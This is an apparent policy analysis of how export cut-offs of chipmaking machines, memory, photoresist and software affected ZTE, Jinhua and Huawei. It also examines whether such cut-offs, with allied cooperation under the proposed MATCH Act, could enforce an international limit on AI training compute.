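Unlike ZTE, Huawei has not reached a settlement that restored its supplies. It has also fought American criminal charges that include sanctions violations and theft of trade secrets, and the case went to trial in 2026, according to Law360's *NY Huawei Case Roars To Life With Historic Corp. RICO Trial*. The cut-off gave the United States about three years of leverage over Huawei's phone chips but did not make Huawei accept American terms.

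### Iran's American fighters

Iran's F-14 fighters are evidence of how long complex machines can run without their maker, which none of these cases shows. Iran received 79 of them from the United States before its 1979 revolution, after which the American technicians left and official deliveries of parts stopped. Iran nevertheless flew the aircraft throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, and some were still flying more than 40 years after the cut-off.

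Iran stripped some of its F-14s to repair others, made simpler parts itself and smuggled in many of the rest. Estimates of how many could fly at once during the war with Iraq vary from fewer than ten to several dozen, so the cut-off clearly weakened the fleet but never grounded all of it. Stopping the leaks took a long time, and the Pentagon sold surplus parts from its own retired F-14s until 2007, when it halted the sales for fear that Iran would obtain them.

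This history supports the forecast that Chinese fabs would lose lithography machines gradually, but 40 years is a misleading guide to how long the machines would last. A fighter that flies 200 hours a year takes 40 years to reach 8,000 hours, which is about how many hours a lithography machine in a busy fab runs in one year. Iran could also keep an aircraft on the ground until a crisis, while a fab loses money whenever its machines are idle. And a fighter can still fly with a poorly tuned radar, but making advanced chips leaves far less room for error.

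But China has more than four times as many immersion machines as Iran had F-14s, and a much larger manufacturing industry to make parts for them. Its engineers have already upgraded some of the machines without ASML's help.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Main supplies lost | Stock at the time | Time until output fell | Time to recovery | What ended the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | American chips and other parts | 1–2 months | Under a month | Ban lifted after 3 months, profit by the fourth quarter | Settlement, helped by Trump's intervention |
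| Jinhua, 2018 | Machines, materials and engineers | Up to about 5 months of materials | Expansion stopped at once, pilot line due to stop within 5 months | At least 6 years, and still not in mass production | Acquittal in 2024, but no settlement of the export ban |
| Huawei, 2020 | Chips made by TSMC | Large, after more than a year of stockpiling | Within months of the last deliveries | 35 months to a new advanced phone chip | Huawei switched to SMIC, and the restrictions remain |
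| Iran's F-14s, 1979 | Parts and technicians | Unknown | Fewer aircraft could fly during the 1980s | Never fully recovered | No formal end |

All three Chinese companies had state support, so it doesn't explain which ones did well. ZTE had received money from the state chip fund, and China's national economic plan for 2016 to 2020 mentioned Jinhua by name. State money could keep a company in business, but the company couldn't quickly buy a replacement for Qualcomm's chips or ASML's engineers.

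A company's maturity mattered more. Huawei could rely on its sales of network equipment while its phone business shrank, and in 2018 it spent the equivalent of $14.8 billion on research, about two and a half times the cost of Jinhua's plant. Jinhua had no other business and was still learning to make its first product. ZTE was mature but had only a month or two of stock, so it would not have had time to redesign its products even if it had found other suppliers.

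Having another supplier probably mattered most. Huawei recovered because SMIC could make an adequate processor, which it could do because Dutch and Japanese companies still sold it machines and serviced them. Jinhua lost American and Dutch support together. If a cut-off hit China's accelerator industry today, the industry would resemble Huawei in its size, its stocks and the warning it has had, but its recovery would depend largely on whether the Netherlands and Japan joined the cut-off.

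Four cases are too few to show how much each of these factors matters, and they aren't a representative sample. The United States chose the Chinese targets, and a government is more likely to impose sanctions where it expects them to hurt. Companies that obeyed because of a threat alone never appear in a list of cut-offs, which makes threats look less effective than they may be. Huawei's recovery is famous because it was exceptional, while a small supplier that closed after losing its imports would get little attention. None of the four cases involved allies openly refusing to cooperate, as they did in the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline.

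The targets were also companies. ZTE's managers wanted to save the business and could do so by accepting monitors and giving up their jobs. A government that had decided to break a compute limit could order its companies to ration supplies and move machines between them, and it could cover their losses for years. It might also care more about the extra computing power than about the money.

### Did the cut-offs speed up replacement?

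China's effort to make its own chips began before 2018. Jinhua and CXMT were two years old when ZTE lost its suppliers that year. The South China Morning Post's *Why US sanctions on ZTE might turn out to be the best* reported during the ban that the state chip fund had already allocated about 140 billion yuan to more than 20 companies and was seeking up to 200 billion more.

Richard Dasher predicted at the time that the ban on ZTE would lead the Chinese government to invest more in semiconductors. The next round of the government's semiconductor fund closed in 2019 at about 204 billion yuan, close to the amount already planned, so the ban doesn't seem to have made it much larger. The 2024 round, which followed the October 2022 controls, was about 70% bigger. That fits the claim that controls increase spending, though the rising cost of fabs and the AI boom could also explain some of the increase.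 The fund is also only one part of Chinese state support.

The cut-offs had a clearer effect on what companies bought. YMTC, which used to buy about half its equipment from American companies, now gets more than half the equipment and materials for its newest fab from Chinese suppliers, according to Wccftech's *China’s YMTC Fires Back at US Chip Restrictions with Three New Fabs*. CXMT, which has faced fewer restrictions, still relies heavily on foreign machines.

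The comparison between the two memory makers is imperfect, because they make different kinds of memory and Chinese toolmakers are better at some steps than others. The government's quota for Chinese equipment also now pushes every fab toward Chinese tools. Even so, YMTC changed suppliers after losing its American ones, and ZTE went back to American chips once it could. Both are what one would expect if cutting off a company's supplies makes it replace its suppliers faster.

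American toolmakers predicted this for years, but they had an obvious interest in doing so, and their sales kept reaching records. Lim (2025) reported in *The U.S.’s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm about Washington’s chip war* that in early 2025 the controls were only starting to hurt the results of Applied Materials and Lam Research. Only sales lost to Chinese competitors, rather than directly to the controls, are evidence of replacement.

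Progress inside China is becoming harder to measure. American Affairs notes that many of the companies involved are unlisted and that leaks to the press are selective. In 2025 the Chinese government also blacklisted TechInsights, whose teardowns supplied much of the evidence on where Huawei's chips came from.

American controls most plausibly helped China pursue a goal it already had, self-reliance, by giving its toolmakers customers, which probably brought some replacements forward by several years. The effect was uneven because a cut-off can create demand at once, but the hardest machines still take years to engineer. Nearly eight years of restrictions on Huawei and more than six on SMIC have helped Chinese companies sell more etching and deposition machines, but China still has no EUV machine of its own in production.

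## Allied consent and Chinese retaliation

Huawei recovered from its cut-off partly because Dutch and Japanese companies kept supplying SMIC. Whether a future cut-off gives any leverage will depend on which governments join it and how long they maintain it once China retaliates.

### Which governments would have to agree

A cut-off works if it completely blocks just one input that China can't replace, but if companies in two countries sell that input, both governments have to stop the sales.

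| Input | Governments that would have to agree | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing of immersion machines | The Netherlands | ASML still services them |
| New immersion machines | The Netherlands and Japan | Some sales continue under Dutch licences |
| Photoresist | Japan | Chinese fabs still buy it |
| Etching and deposition machines | The United States and Japan | American firms can't supply advanced fabs, but Japanese firms can sell them less advanced equipment |
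| HBM | South Korea and the United States | Under a US ban since December 2024, with some smuggling |
| Design software | The United States | Mostly available again since July 2025 |

Germany's main role is in lithography. Zeiss makes the lenses and says it sells them only to ASML, so a Dutch ban would also cut off most of the lenses. Siemens, the German company that owns one of the three big software vendors, obeyed the American restrictions in 2025.

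A government that stays out of a cut-off can undo much of it, because its companies can take over the customers that others abandon.

### What the MATCH Act would do

With the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), members of Congress are trying to get allied agreement or manage without it. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts and Democratic Senator Andy Kim announced the bill in April 2026, alongside a House version led by Republican Michael Baumgartner.

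*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes a bill that would ban selling or servicing the most essential chipmaking machines anywhere in China, except at fabs that American or allied companies control. It would also cut off equipment, servicing and technical support to all fabs run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Allied governments would have 150 days to match these rules. After that, the Commerce Department would use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to impose them on foreign machines that rely on American software, technology or components.

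*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), the House sponsors' summary from the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, says the countrywide ban would cover at least immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching machines, which etch at very low temperatures. ChinaTalk found the House and Senate bills identical in substance. The Senate bill puts more emphasis on incentives for allies, while the House bill leans more toward compelling them.

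In June Baumgartner proposed adding a revised version to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) is easier on allies in some ways. They would have 240 days, and the Commerce Secretary could extend this once by up to 60 days if they were taking concrete steps. Servicing would need a licence instead of being banned outright. Officials would have to presume against licences for sales, but the text is less clear about licences for servicing.

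The June version is also broader. It claims control over any foreign machine that contains any American content or a chip presumed to come from American technology. Its definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice. It covers every Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips and every Chinese toolmaker, so it would also restrict the foreign parts that Aishengna and others need. Officials would have to consider whether to control lasers, light sources and optics, and explain any they left out. This requirement partly answers ChinaTalk's doubt about whether laser suppliers could keep delivering after ASML's engineers left.

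If an ally adopted all the required controls, Washington could lift its own controls on goods from that country. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules, for instance by granting licences too freely. The June version would expire after five years, so if it became law in December 2026, it would lapse at the end of 2031, just as foreign parts for Chinese lithography machines might start to give more leverage.

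By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Congressional leaders then agreed to add the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the final bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

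Scott gave the last approval the measures needed to go into the bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also reports that allies would again have 150 days, and that negotiators had softened the servicing ban so that ASML could service restricted machines with American permission. Congress had not yet published the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act now has a good chance of becoming law. The softer servicing rule matters a lot because an administration that wanted better relations with Beijing could grant the licences.

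### The Dutch objection and the sponsors' reply

The Dutch government already restricts what ASML can sell to China, but it opposes Washington making these decisions for it. Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", as reported in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He called the government's opposition a matter of national interest and objected in particular to foreign laws that override Dutch decisions on national security.

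The Dutch government would rather judge exports case by case and coordinate with allies voluntarily. It also fears that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese chipmaking, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Huang makes the same argument about accelerators. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports Sjoerdsma's warning that ASML might be unable to do any business in China.

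ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025 and expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from there. According to IO+, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15%. That seems too much for servicing alone, because ASML gets only about 28% of its revenue from installed machines worldwide, and China would have to account for half of that. The estimate may include lost sales of new machines.

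Other European officials took the same position within days of Sjoerdsma's speech. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen opposed the bill's extraterritorial reach during a visit to Beijing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and EU Trade Commissioner Maros Sefcovic said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Chinese state media have an interest in publicising a split between allies, but Quell's report for a Dutch news site confirms the dispute.

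The Netherlands is trying to get the MATCH Act removed from the defence bill, with help from the European Commission, Germany and France. If that fails, it will ask Washington not to enforce the law and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). Neither step would require ASML to defy the United States.

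The bill's sponsors reply that Washington has already tried persuasion. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan go back at least to the Biden administration, yet both countries still let their companies service machines that they could no longer sell to the same fabs. Ricketts's office says allied companies have filled orders that American companies had to refuse. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted customers grew rapidly after 2022, which supports that claim.

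In a statement supporting the bill, McGuire says chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and the United States' third largest. McGuire uses this ranking to show how much equipment still reaches China. It also helps explain Dutch resistance, since the Netherlands has more of its trade with China at stake than the United States does.

European critics also complain that Washington wants ASML to stop servicing older machines but lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Passing the AI Overwatch Act in the same package would weaken that complaint, although the United States would still make the rules for both companies.

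### Japan and South Korea

Japan, like the Netherlands, accepts some controls but still lets its companies service machines at Chinese fabs. Japanese lobbying for Tokyo Electron in 2024 suggests that Japan would resist losing more trade with China.

Washington could probably force Japan to restrict exports of machines more easily than exports of photoresist. The FDPR covers nearly every machine because of the chips inside, but photoresist contains no chips. The United States would have to show that the resist, or the plant that made it, depended on American technology. A fast cut-off would therefore probably need Japan's willing cooperation.

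HBM is made with American tools, so the United States could ban Korean sales to China without waiting for a Korean law. But Samsung rushed shipments to China before the 2024 deadline, which shows the limits of compliance that an ally's government doesn't actively support. If the South Korean government had wanted the ban to work, it could have asked Samsung to stop sooner.

South Korea is also vulnerable to retaliation inside China, where Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory factories. The June text exempts existing foreign-owned factories from the bans, so American law would not shut off their equipment or servicing. China could still put pressure on the factories if South Korea joined a wider cut-off.

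### The Soviet pipeline in 1982

The United States has tried to impose its export rules on allied companies before. In 1982, after a crackdown in Poland, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. It did so with little consultation, and West European governments told companies to carry on. Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

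ChinaTalk uses this case to show how a cut-off can fail when allies refuse to cooperate, but gives several reasons why the MATCH Act might go better:

- The pipeline order surprised the allies, whereas the United States has been discussing chip equipment with the Netherlands and Japan for years.
- Both governments have tacitly let Washington use the FDPR to stop smuggling of banned machines through other countries.
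- Western Europe saw Soviet gas as vital to its energy security, while a ban on chip equipment would mainly hurt a few companies.
- The allies have put up with worse, including American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO.

The recent Dutch statements weaken some of these points. Sjoerdsma says the dispute is about sovereignty and security as well as ASML's profits. Letting Washington pursue smugglers is a much smaller concession than letting it decide what ASML may do openly, with Dutch permission. ChinaTalk's point about the long negotiations is stronger, although years of talks could also have convinced the Dutch that Washington won't accept a refusal.

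ASML's dependence on American technology may matter more than any of these. If the company obeyed a Dutch order to keep servicing Chinese fabs, it could face fines and lose access to American components, including lasers from its subsidiary Cymer. ASML needs those components to serve all its customers, and about 80% of its sales are outside China, so it would probably obey the US government even if the Dutch government objected.

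China is trying to make that choice harder. In April 2026, its State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws that China considers unlawfully extraterritorial. IO+ warns that ASML could face legal trouble in China for complying with American rules. The company could then break American law by servicing its machines in China, or Chinese law by refusing to.

### Rare earths and the suspended affiliates rule

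China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

In October 2025, China announced controls on five more elements and on some processing equipment and battery materials. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), these rules were the first to cover goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the FDPR covers goods made with American technology.

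The United States had just extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on the Entity List. In November 2025, after a summit between Trump and Xi, each side suspended its new rules for a year. China kept the April licensing system, so it could still slow exports of the seven original elements without announcing a new ban.

When the year ended, both governments extended their suspensions rather than letting the rules take effect or withdrawing them. The US export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, suspended the affiliates rule for another two months, until 10 January 2027, in its notice *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended its suspension to the same date on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Ma (2026) reports in *China extends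 pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that the two sides had held a video call three days earlier.

Later that month Trump and Xi met again, and China extended another suspension. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China's near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States will stay on hold until 27 January. The two leaders also planned to meet at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). If Congress passes the MATCH Act in December, China will have to decide how to respond just before both suspensions expire.

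Chinese retaliation, or the threat of it, has already shortened two American export restrictions. In 2025 the United States lifted its general ban on chip design software as part of a deal over rare earths, and later that year it suspended the affiliates rule. Neither restriction lasted long enough to hurt Chinese production much.

Other controls, including the equipment rules of 2022 and the HBM ban of 2024, are still in force. On 16 November 2026 the United States issued its new rule on remote access to chips. Beijing condemned it as economic coercion but still extended the suspension of its embargo on gallium and germanium eight days later. So China doesn't answer every new control with a mineral embargo, at least while it is negotiating.

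Both measures that Washington gave up were new and affected a great many Chinese companies at once. A cut-off to enforce a compute limit would probably be broad too, and so more likely to provoke serious retaliation. The United States might hold out longer if it believed China had broken an important agreement, but neither 2025 episode tested that.

Being able to blame Congress might help American negotiators resist, but ChinaTalk concedes that Beijing might not care who was responsible. In July the Chinese government was already denouncing the plan to add chip controls to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

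### How much politics shortens the windows

Allied delay loses more time than the delay itself lasts, because the target can stock up while governments negotiate. In the first section's invented example, the target starts with 1,200 units, uses 100 a month, can still get 40 a month after a cut-off, and will have a full replacement 48 months after it breaches the limit. During the delay, it either buys what it needs each month or buys twice as much.

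| Time before allies join the cut-off | Leverage window with normal purchases | Leverage window with doubled purchases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 months | 28 months |
| 5 months (about 150 days) | 23 months | 15 months |
| 8 months (about 240 days) | 20 months | 7 months |
| 10 months (about 300 days) | 18 months | 1 month |

If allies delay for 10 months and the target doubles its purchases during that time, it adds 1,000 units to its stock. The resulting 2,200 units last 37 months after the cut-off, so production falls in month 47, a month before the replacement arrives. The actual allied delay after October 2022 was about this long. Delay would help the target less with photoresist, which is perishable, and with any input whose suppliers refused unusually large orders.

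Politics has so far done little to weaken the leverage from EUV machines, which the Dutch have refused to let China buy for seven years. The HBM ban has also held. It should provide leverage until 2027 or 2028 unless Washington trades it away, so when that leverage ends depends mostly on CXMT's yields and on smuggling.

Withholding servicing can't help enforce compute limits until the Dutch government agrees to it or the United States compels ASML to stop. If the MATCH Act became law at the end of December 2026 with a 150-day deadline, American controls could begin around the end of May 2027. IO+ expects yields to suffer 12 to 18 months after servicing stops, which would put the first real damage in mid-to-late 2028. Licences or a new trade deal could further delay that damage or prevent it.

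Photoresist could give the fastest leverage, but only if Japan chose to use it against one of its largest customers. The United States can restrict design software without allied consent, but politics has limited this leverage the most. The United States gave up its 2025 ban after about 40 days, long before the ban could affect most new Chinese designs.

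## Whether withholding supplies can enforce a compute limit

A cut-off could fail to enforce a compute limit even if every ally joined it. Withholding supplies slows a rival whenever it reduces the number of chips the rival can make, but it enforces the limit only if the rival expects to be worse off breaking the limit than keeping it.

### What enforcement requires

The parties have to agree on what counts as a breach and be able to detect one. The penalty has to take effect before the violator gets most of what it wanted, and end when the violator complies again. ZTE's settlement met these conditions fairly well, but a compute limit would bind a government instead of a company.

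Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above that limit. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility, and the coalition could cap annual chip production. The draft measures computing power mainly by arithmetic speed, the definition under which withholding HBM gives the least leverage.

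Detection would be fast if the rules worked as written. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days. A suspected country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the coalition approving an inspection. Supply cut-offs work far more slowly. The HBM ban took an estimated 18 to 24 months to cause a shortage at Huawei.

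The draft also requires a country that uses sabotage or military force against a violator to state publicly what would make it stop, and to stop once the coalition confirms that the violation is over. It sets no such terms for the trade restrictions that would normally come first, so a supply cut-off would need its own terms for ending.

A bigger difficulty is that China could presumably block a finding against itself, or an inspection of a suspected Chinese site. The coalition's Executive Council would start with only the United States and China as members, and it would act by consensus. If China broke the agreement, the United States and its allies would probably have to cut off supplies on their own authority, and China could call that a breach too.

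### Existing chips keep running

Withholding supplies limits the production of new chips but doesn't disable existing ones. In a hypothetical example, a state already has 3 million H100-equivalents, the most an agreement allows, and its factories can make another 1 million a year. It breaks the agreement by adding all of their output to its stock. Supplies are later cut off, which reduces output to 0.4 million a year.

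The delay in the table runs from the start of the breach until output falls. It includes the time other governments take to notice and respond, as well as the onset delay.

| Delay before output falls | Time to exceed the cap by 1 million | Excess after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 0.8 million |
| 6 months | 21 months | 1.1 million |
| 12 months | 12 months | 1.4 million |
| 20 months | 12 months | 1.8 million |
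| No cut-off | 12 months | 2 million |

If a supply cut-off reduces output immediately, the state needs 30 months instead of 12 to make its next million chips. If the cut-off takes 20 months to reduce output, the state still makes them in 12, even if other governments respond on the first day.

A state might not need any new chips to break a limit on training. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach their limit of 10²⁴ operations in just under three hours. If three million worked together equally well, they could reach it in less than six minutes and finish a run a thousand times larger in about four days. A shortage of memory or spare parts would not matter in that time.

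Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in place shortens the time a violator needs. They think rebuilding could take a decade or more if countries instead dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips under monitoring so that people could go on using existing AI models. Their draft relies on inspectors who can have the chips turned off, and cutting off supplies can't replace those inspectors.

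Cutting off supplies would also not reveal hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips would be hard to locate. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners that the data don't name. Many of those owners are probably ordinary businesses, but an agreement that relied on controlling new supplies would start with the owners of many existing chips unknown.

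### Leverage that governments have already used

Governments can't threaten to withhold an input that China already can't buy. They can turn an existing ban into leverage only by offering to lift it in return for compliance.

| Input | Situation in December 2026 | Possible use in an agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | US ban since 2024 | Reward | Buyers can store it, and every stack helps make another accelerator |
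| EUV machines | Never sold to China | Reward | A machine could keep printing chips long after a breach |
| Servicing of immersion machines | ASML provides it | Threat | Output may take months or years to fall |
| Photoresist | Japanese firms sell it | Threat | A ban would also hit many fabs that don't make AI chips |
| Design software | Mostly available | Threat | Fabs can keep making existing designs |

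If Washington granted few licences, the MATCH Act could cut off servicing, which Washington could then offer to restore as a reward but could no longer threaten to withdraw. That might be reasonable for a government that cares mainly about its lead over China, but it would weaken the position of one that expected to negotiate a compute limit in 2028, because Chinese companies would have time to adapt before the talks began.

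Saving leverage is also risky, because Chinese replacements may make it worthless before governments need it. How long to wait depends on how soon an agreement is likely, which nobody knows.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency found that they followed its safety rules. Countries that lost access could regain it by complying. Belfield points out that this would at least offer China a way out of the current controls.

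The proposal assumes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon make them outdated. That is a good argument about a company competing with the best AI developers, but a weaker one about a compute limit, since old chips still add computing power. Huawei made hundreds of thousands of accelerators from stockpiled memory that was already out of date. Belfield also cited assessments that domestic supply was "years if not decades away". Two years later, China still lacks a fully independent supply chain, but Huawei alone will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026.

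### Small deliveries instead of large sales

If governments lifted a ban as a reward, China would become dependent again, but it could also stock up. How much it could store would depend on the size of the deliveries.

The invented country from the first section uses 100 units of an input a month and makes 40 itself. Deliveries of 60 a month would meet its needs exactly. Deliveries of 80 would let it stockpile 20 a month, or 480 in two years. After a new cut-off, that stockpile would cover the monthly shortfall of 60 for eight months.

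The country could still build a stockpile from deliveries of 60 by making fewer chips. If it halved production for a year, it would save 600 units, enough to cover the shortfall for ten months. But it would lose half a year's output, and suppliers might notice that its factories had slowed down.

A country that kept its promises would also want a reserve, in case a shipment arrived late or an unrelated dispute interrupted trade. Three months' supply, or 300 units, would delay the effect of a cut-off by five months. The two sides would have to bargain over the reserve, because it would weaken the threat of a cut-off as well as protect the buyer from accidental shortages.

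Photoresist suits this arrangement because buyers can't store it for long. They can't stockpile servicing either, although they can stockpile spare parts, and local engineers learn from the visits. Software vendors could issue licence keys that last a few months instead of several years. HBM is a poor fit because it keeps well and takes up little space, so suppliers would need to match deliveries closely to the number of accelerators the agreement allowed.

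Chipmaking machines are the hardest supply to ration, because once a fab has installed one, the seller can withhold only servicing, parts and materials. Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction in their draft, under which members could normally sell each other AI chips but would need the approval of the whole Executive Council to sell chipmaking machines.

Metered supply might also give China less reason to rush to replace foreign supplies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones let it keep evading them. The model favours controls between these extremes, but it is about export controls in general, not deliveries under an agreement. But Beijing's rule that half of new fab equipment must be Chinese suggests that China would keep developing replacements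 even while foreign supplies were arriving.

### What the agreement proposals assume about supply

Published proposals rely heavily on the fact that few companies can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide hardware control into stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They consider keeping new chips under control achievable today because so few companies supply advanced packaging, HBM and EUV machines. They write that the world could halt production at a handful of sites if monitoring failed. They expect supply to remain concentrated "in the coming years".

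China has already found ways to avoid much of this dependence. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, about 57% of Huawei's new computing power in 2026 will come from accelerators that need none of the foreign supplies on Koopmanschap and Barten's list. If foreign suppliers withheld everything on the list, Huawei could therefore still produce more than half of its output. Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86% of the world's AI accelerators, but that company can't stop Huawei's production by refusing to sell.

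Concentrated chip production makes a compute limit easier to monitor than to enforce by withholding supplies. China's advanced production is also concentrated, in a few large fabs that would be very hard to hide, so inspectors could watch them if China agreed. But unless other governments use force, only the Chinese government can order a Chinese fab to stop.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that countries could already detect the construction of new fabs and verify that existing ones had shut down. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a lot of evidence. Checking that a working fab made no more than an agreed number of chips would take significantly more preparation. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a cap, although most governments would find a cap easier to accept.

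Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic supply chain. They also worry that a country could join the agreement, build up its chip industry and then leave, so they propose judging the risk of withdrawal before approving any sale of chipmaking machines. That might have worked well in 2015, but China now has hundreds of immersion machines and has begun making its own. A rule about sales between countries doesn't cover machines that China makes for its own use.

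Two other parts of the draft would do more. One would restrict research on better ways of making AI chips. If China complied, its work on EUV and newer processes would slow or stop, and foreign leverage would last longer. But Beijing would have to give up the self-reliance it has pursued for more than a decade. Enforcement would also be hard because the main chip companies employ about a million people, so Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the companies instead of individuals.

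The draft would also make a departing country give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking machines. If suppliers stopped deliveries as soon as it gave notice, a 12-month onset delay would end by the time it left, and a 20-month delay would last another eight months. But a country planning to build more chips would have little reason to wait out the notice period or hand anything over. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for such a handover, and note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept working on nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

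### Suppliers' records as evidence

Foreign suppliers might be more useful as a source of information than as a means of punishment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many small sites. The draft treaty would have inspectors use sales records from chipmakers, including Huawei. But Huawei is subject to Chinese law, so records from foreign suppliers would be a valuable independent check.

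Memory deliveries are the simplest case. Suppose foreign companies sold China 1.2 million HBM stacks in a year, Huawei used eight in each accelerator, and 80% of the finished packages worked. Those stacks would be enough for 120,000 working accelerators. If China declared only 90,000, inspectors could ask what had happened to the other 300,000 stacks.

Service records could help estimate how many logic dies were made. In another invented case, ASML's data show that a group of fabs ran wafers through its machines 6 million times in a year. If each wafer needs 60 passes, the fabs processed 100,000 wafers. At 30 working dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator, they could have made up to 1.5 million accelerators. If half of those wafers were for phone chips, the maximum would be 750,000. Engineers who visited the fabs might be able to narrow the range, and wear on the lasers would give a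 rough check on the number of passes.

Customs records could also help track chips. Ansari considers trade data usable for this today and cites research that used it to identify countries through which companies evaded export controls.

All of these estimates would become less reliable as China replaced its imports. Foreign companies' sales records don't include CXMT's memory, and ASML has no data on Aishengna's machines. By the early 2030s, foreign records might cover only a small part of production. Suppliers would also have to share commercial secrets, and if their engineers reported to inspectors, Chinese fabs would have another reason to replace those suppliers.

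A cut-off would remove much of this evidence just when other governments needed it, because suppliers can't report on customers they no longer serve. Those governments would then find it harder to tell whether China was complying again, and so when to restore supplies. An agreement could reduce the problem by letting inspectors keep visiting fabs during a cut-off, or by withholding parts while engineers continued to read the machines' data. But China might well refuse to allow those visits while it was being punished.

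### How far a cut-off could enforce a limit

The strongest argument for using these dependencies is that chips wear out, so a state can't stay at a cap without replacing some of its chips every year. Suppose the state with 3 million H100-equivalents loses a fifth of its stock each year. It would need 600,000 replacements a year, so a cut-off that reduced its output to 400,000 would make its stock shrink.

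If the cut-off took effect at once and lasted four years, it would penalize the state, leaving it with about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, fewer than it could have kept by complying. If the cut-off took 20 months to take effect, the state's stock would rise to about 3.6 million, then fall to about 3 million by the end of the fourth year. The cut-off would eventually reverse the breach, but only after the state had spent nearly four years above the cap.

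These figures depend heavily on how long chips last. A state that had built most of its chips recently would lose fewer at first, and it could keep old ones running by spending more on electricity and repairs. Even so, an early shortage could give other governments time to negotiate or prepare a stronger response. In the simpler example, where chips didn't wear out, an immediate cut-off gave them 18 more months before the state was a million chips over the cap.

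Withholding supplies could also matter more if governments agreed on a limit early. Barnett and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If a country's stock is about to grow tenfold, nine-tenths of its future computing power doesn't exist yet. They think a worldwide pause in chip production could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips. But that argument assumes all production stops, and a supply cut-off would leave China's domestic production running.

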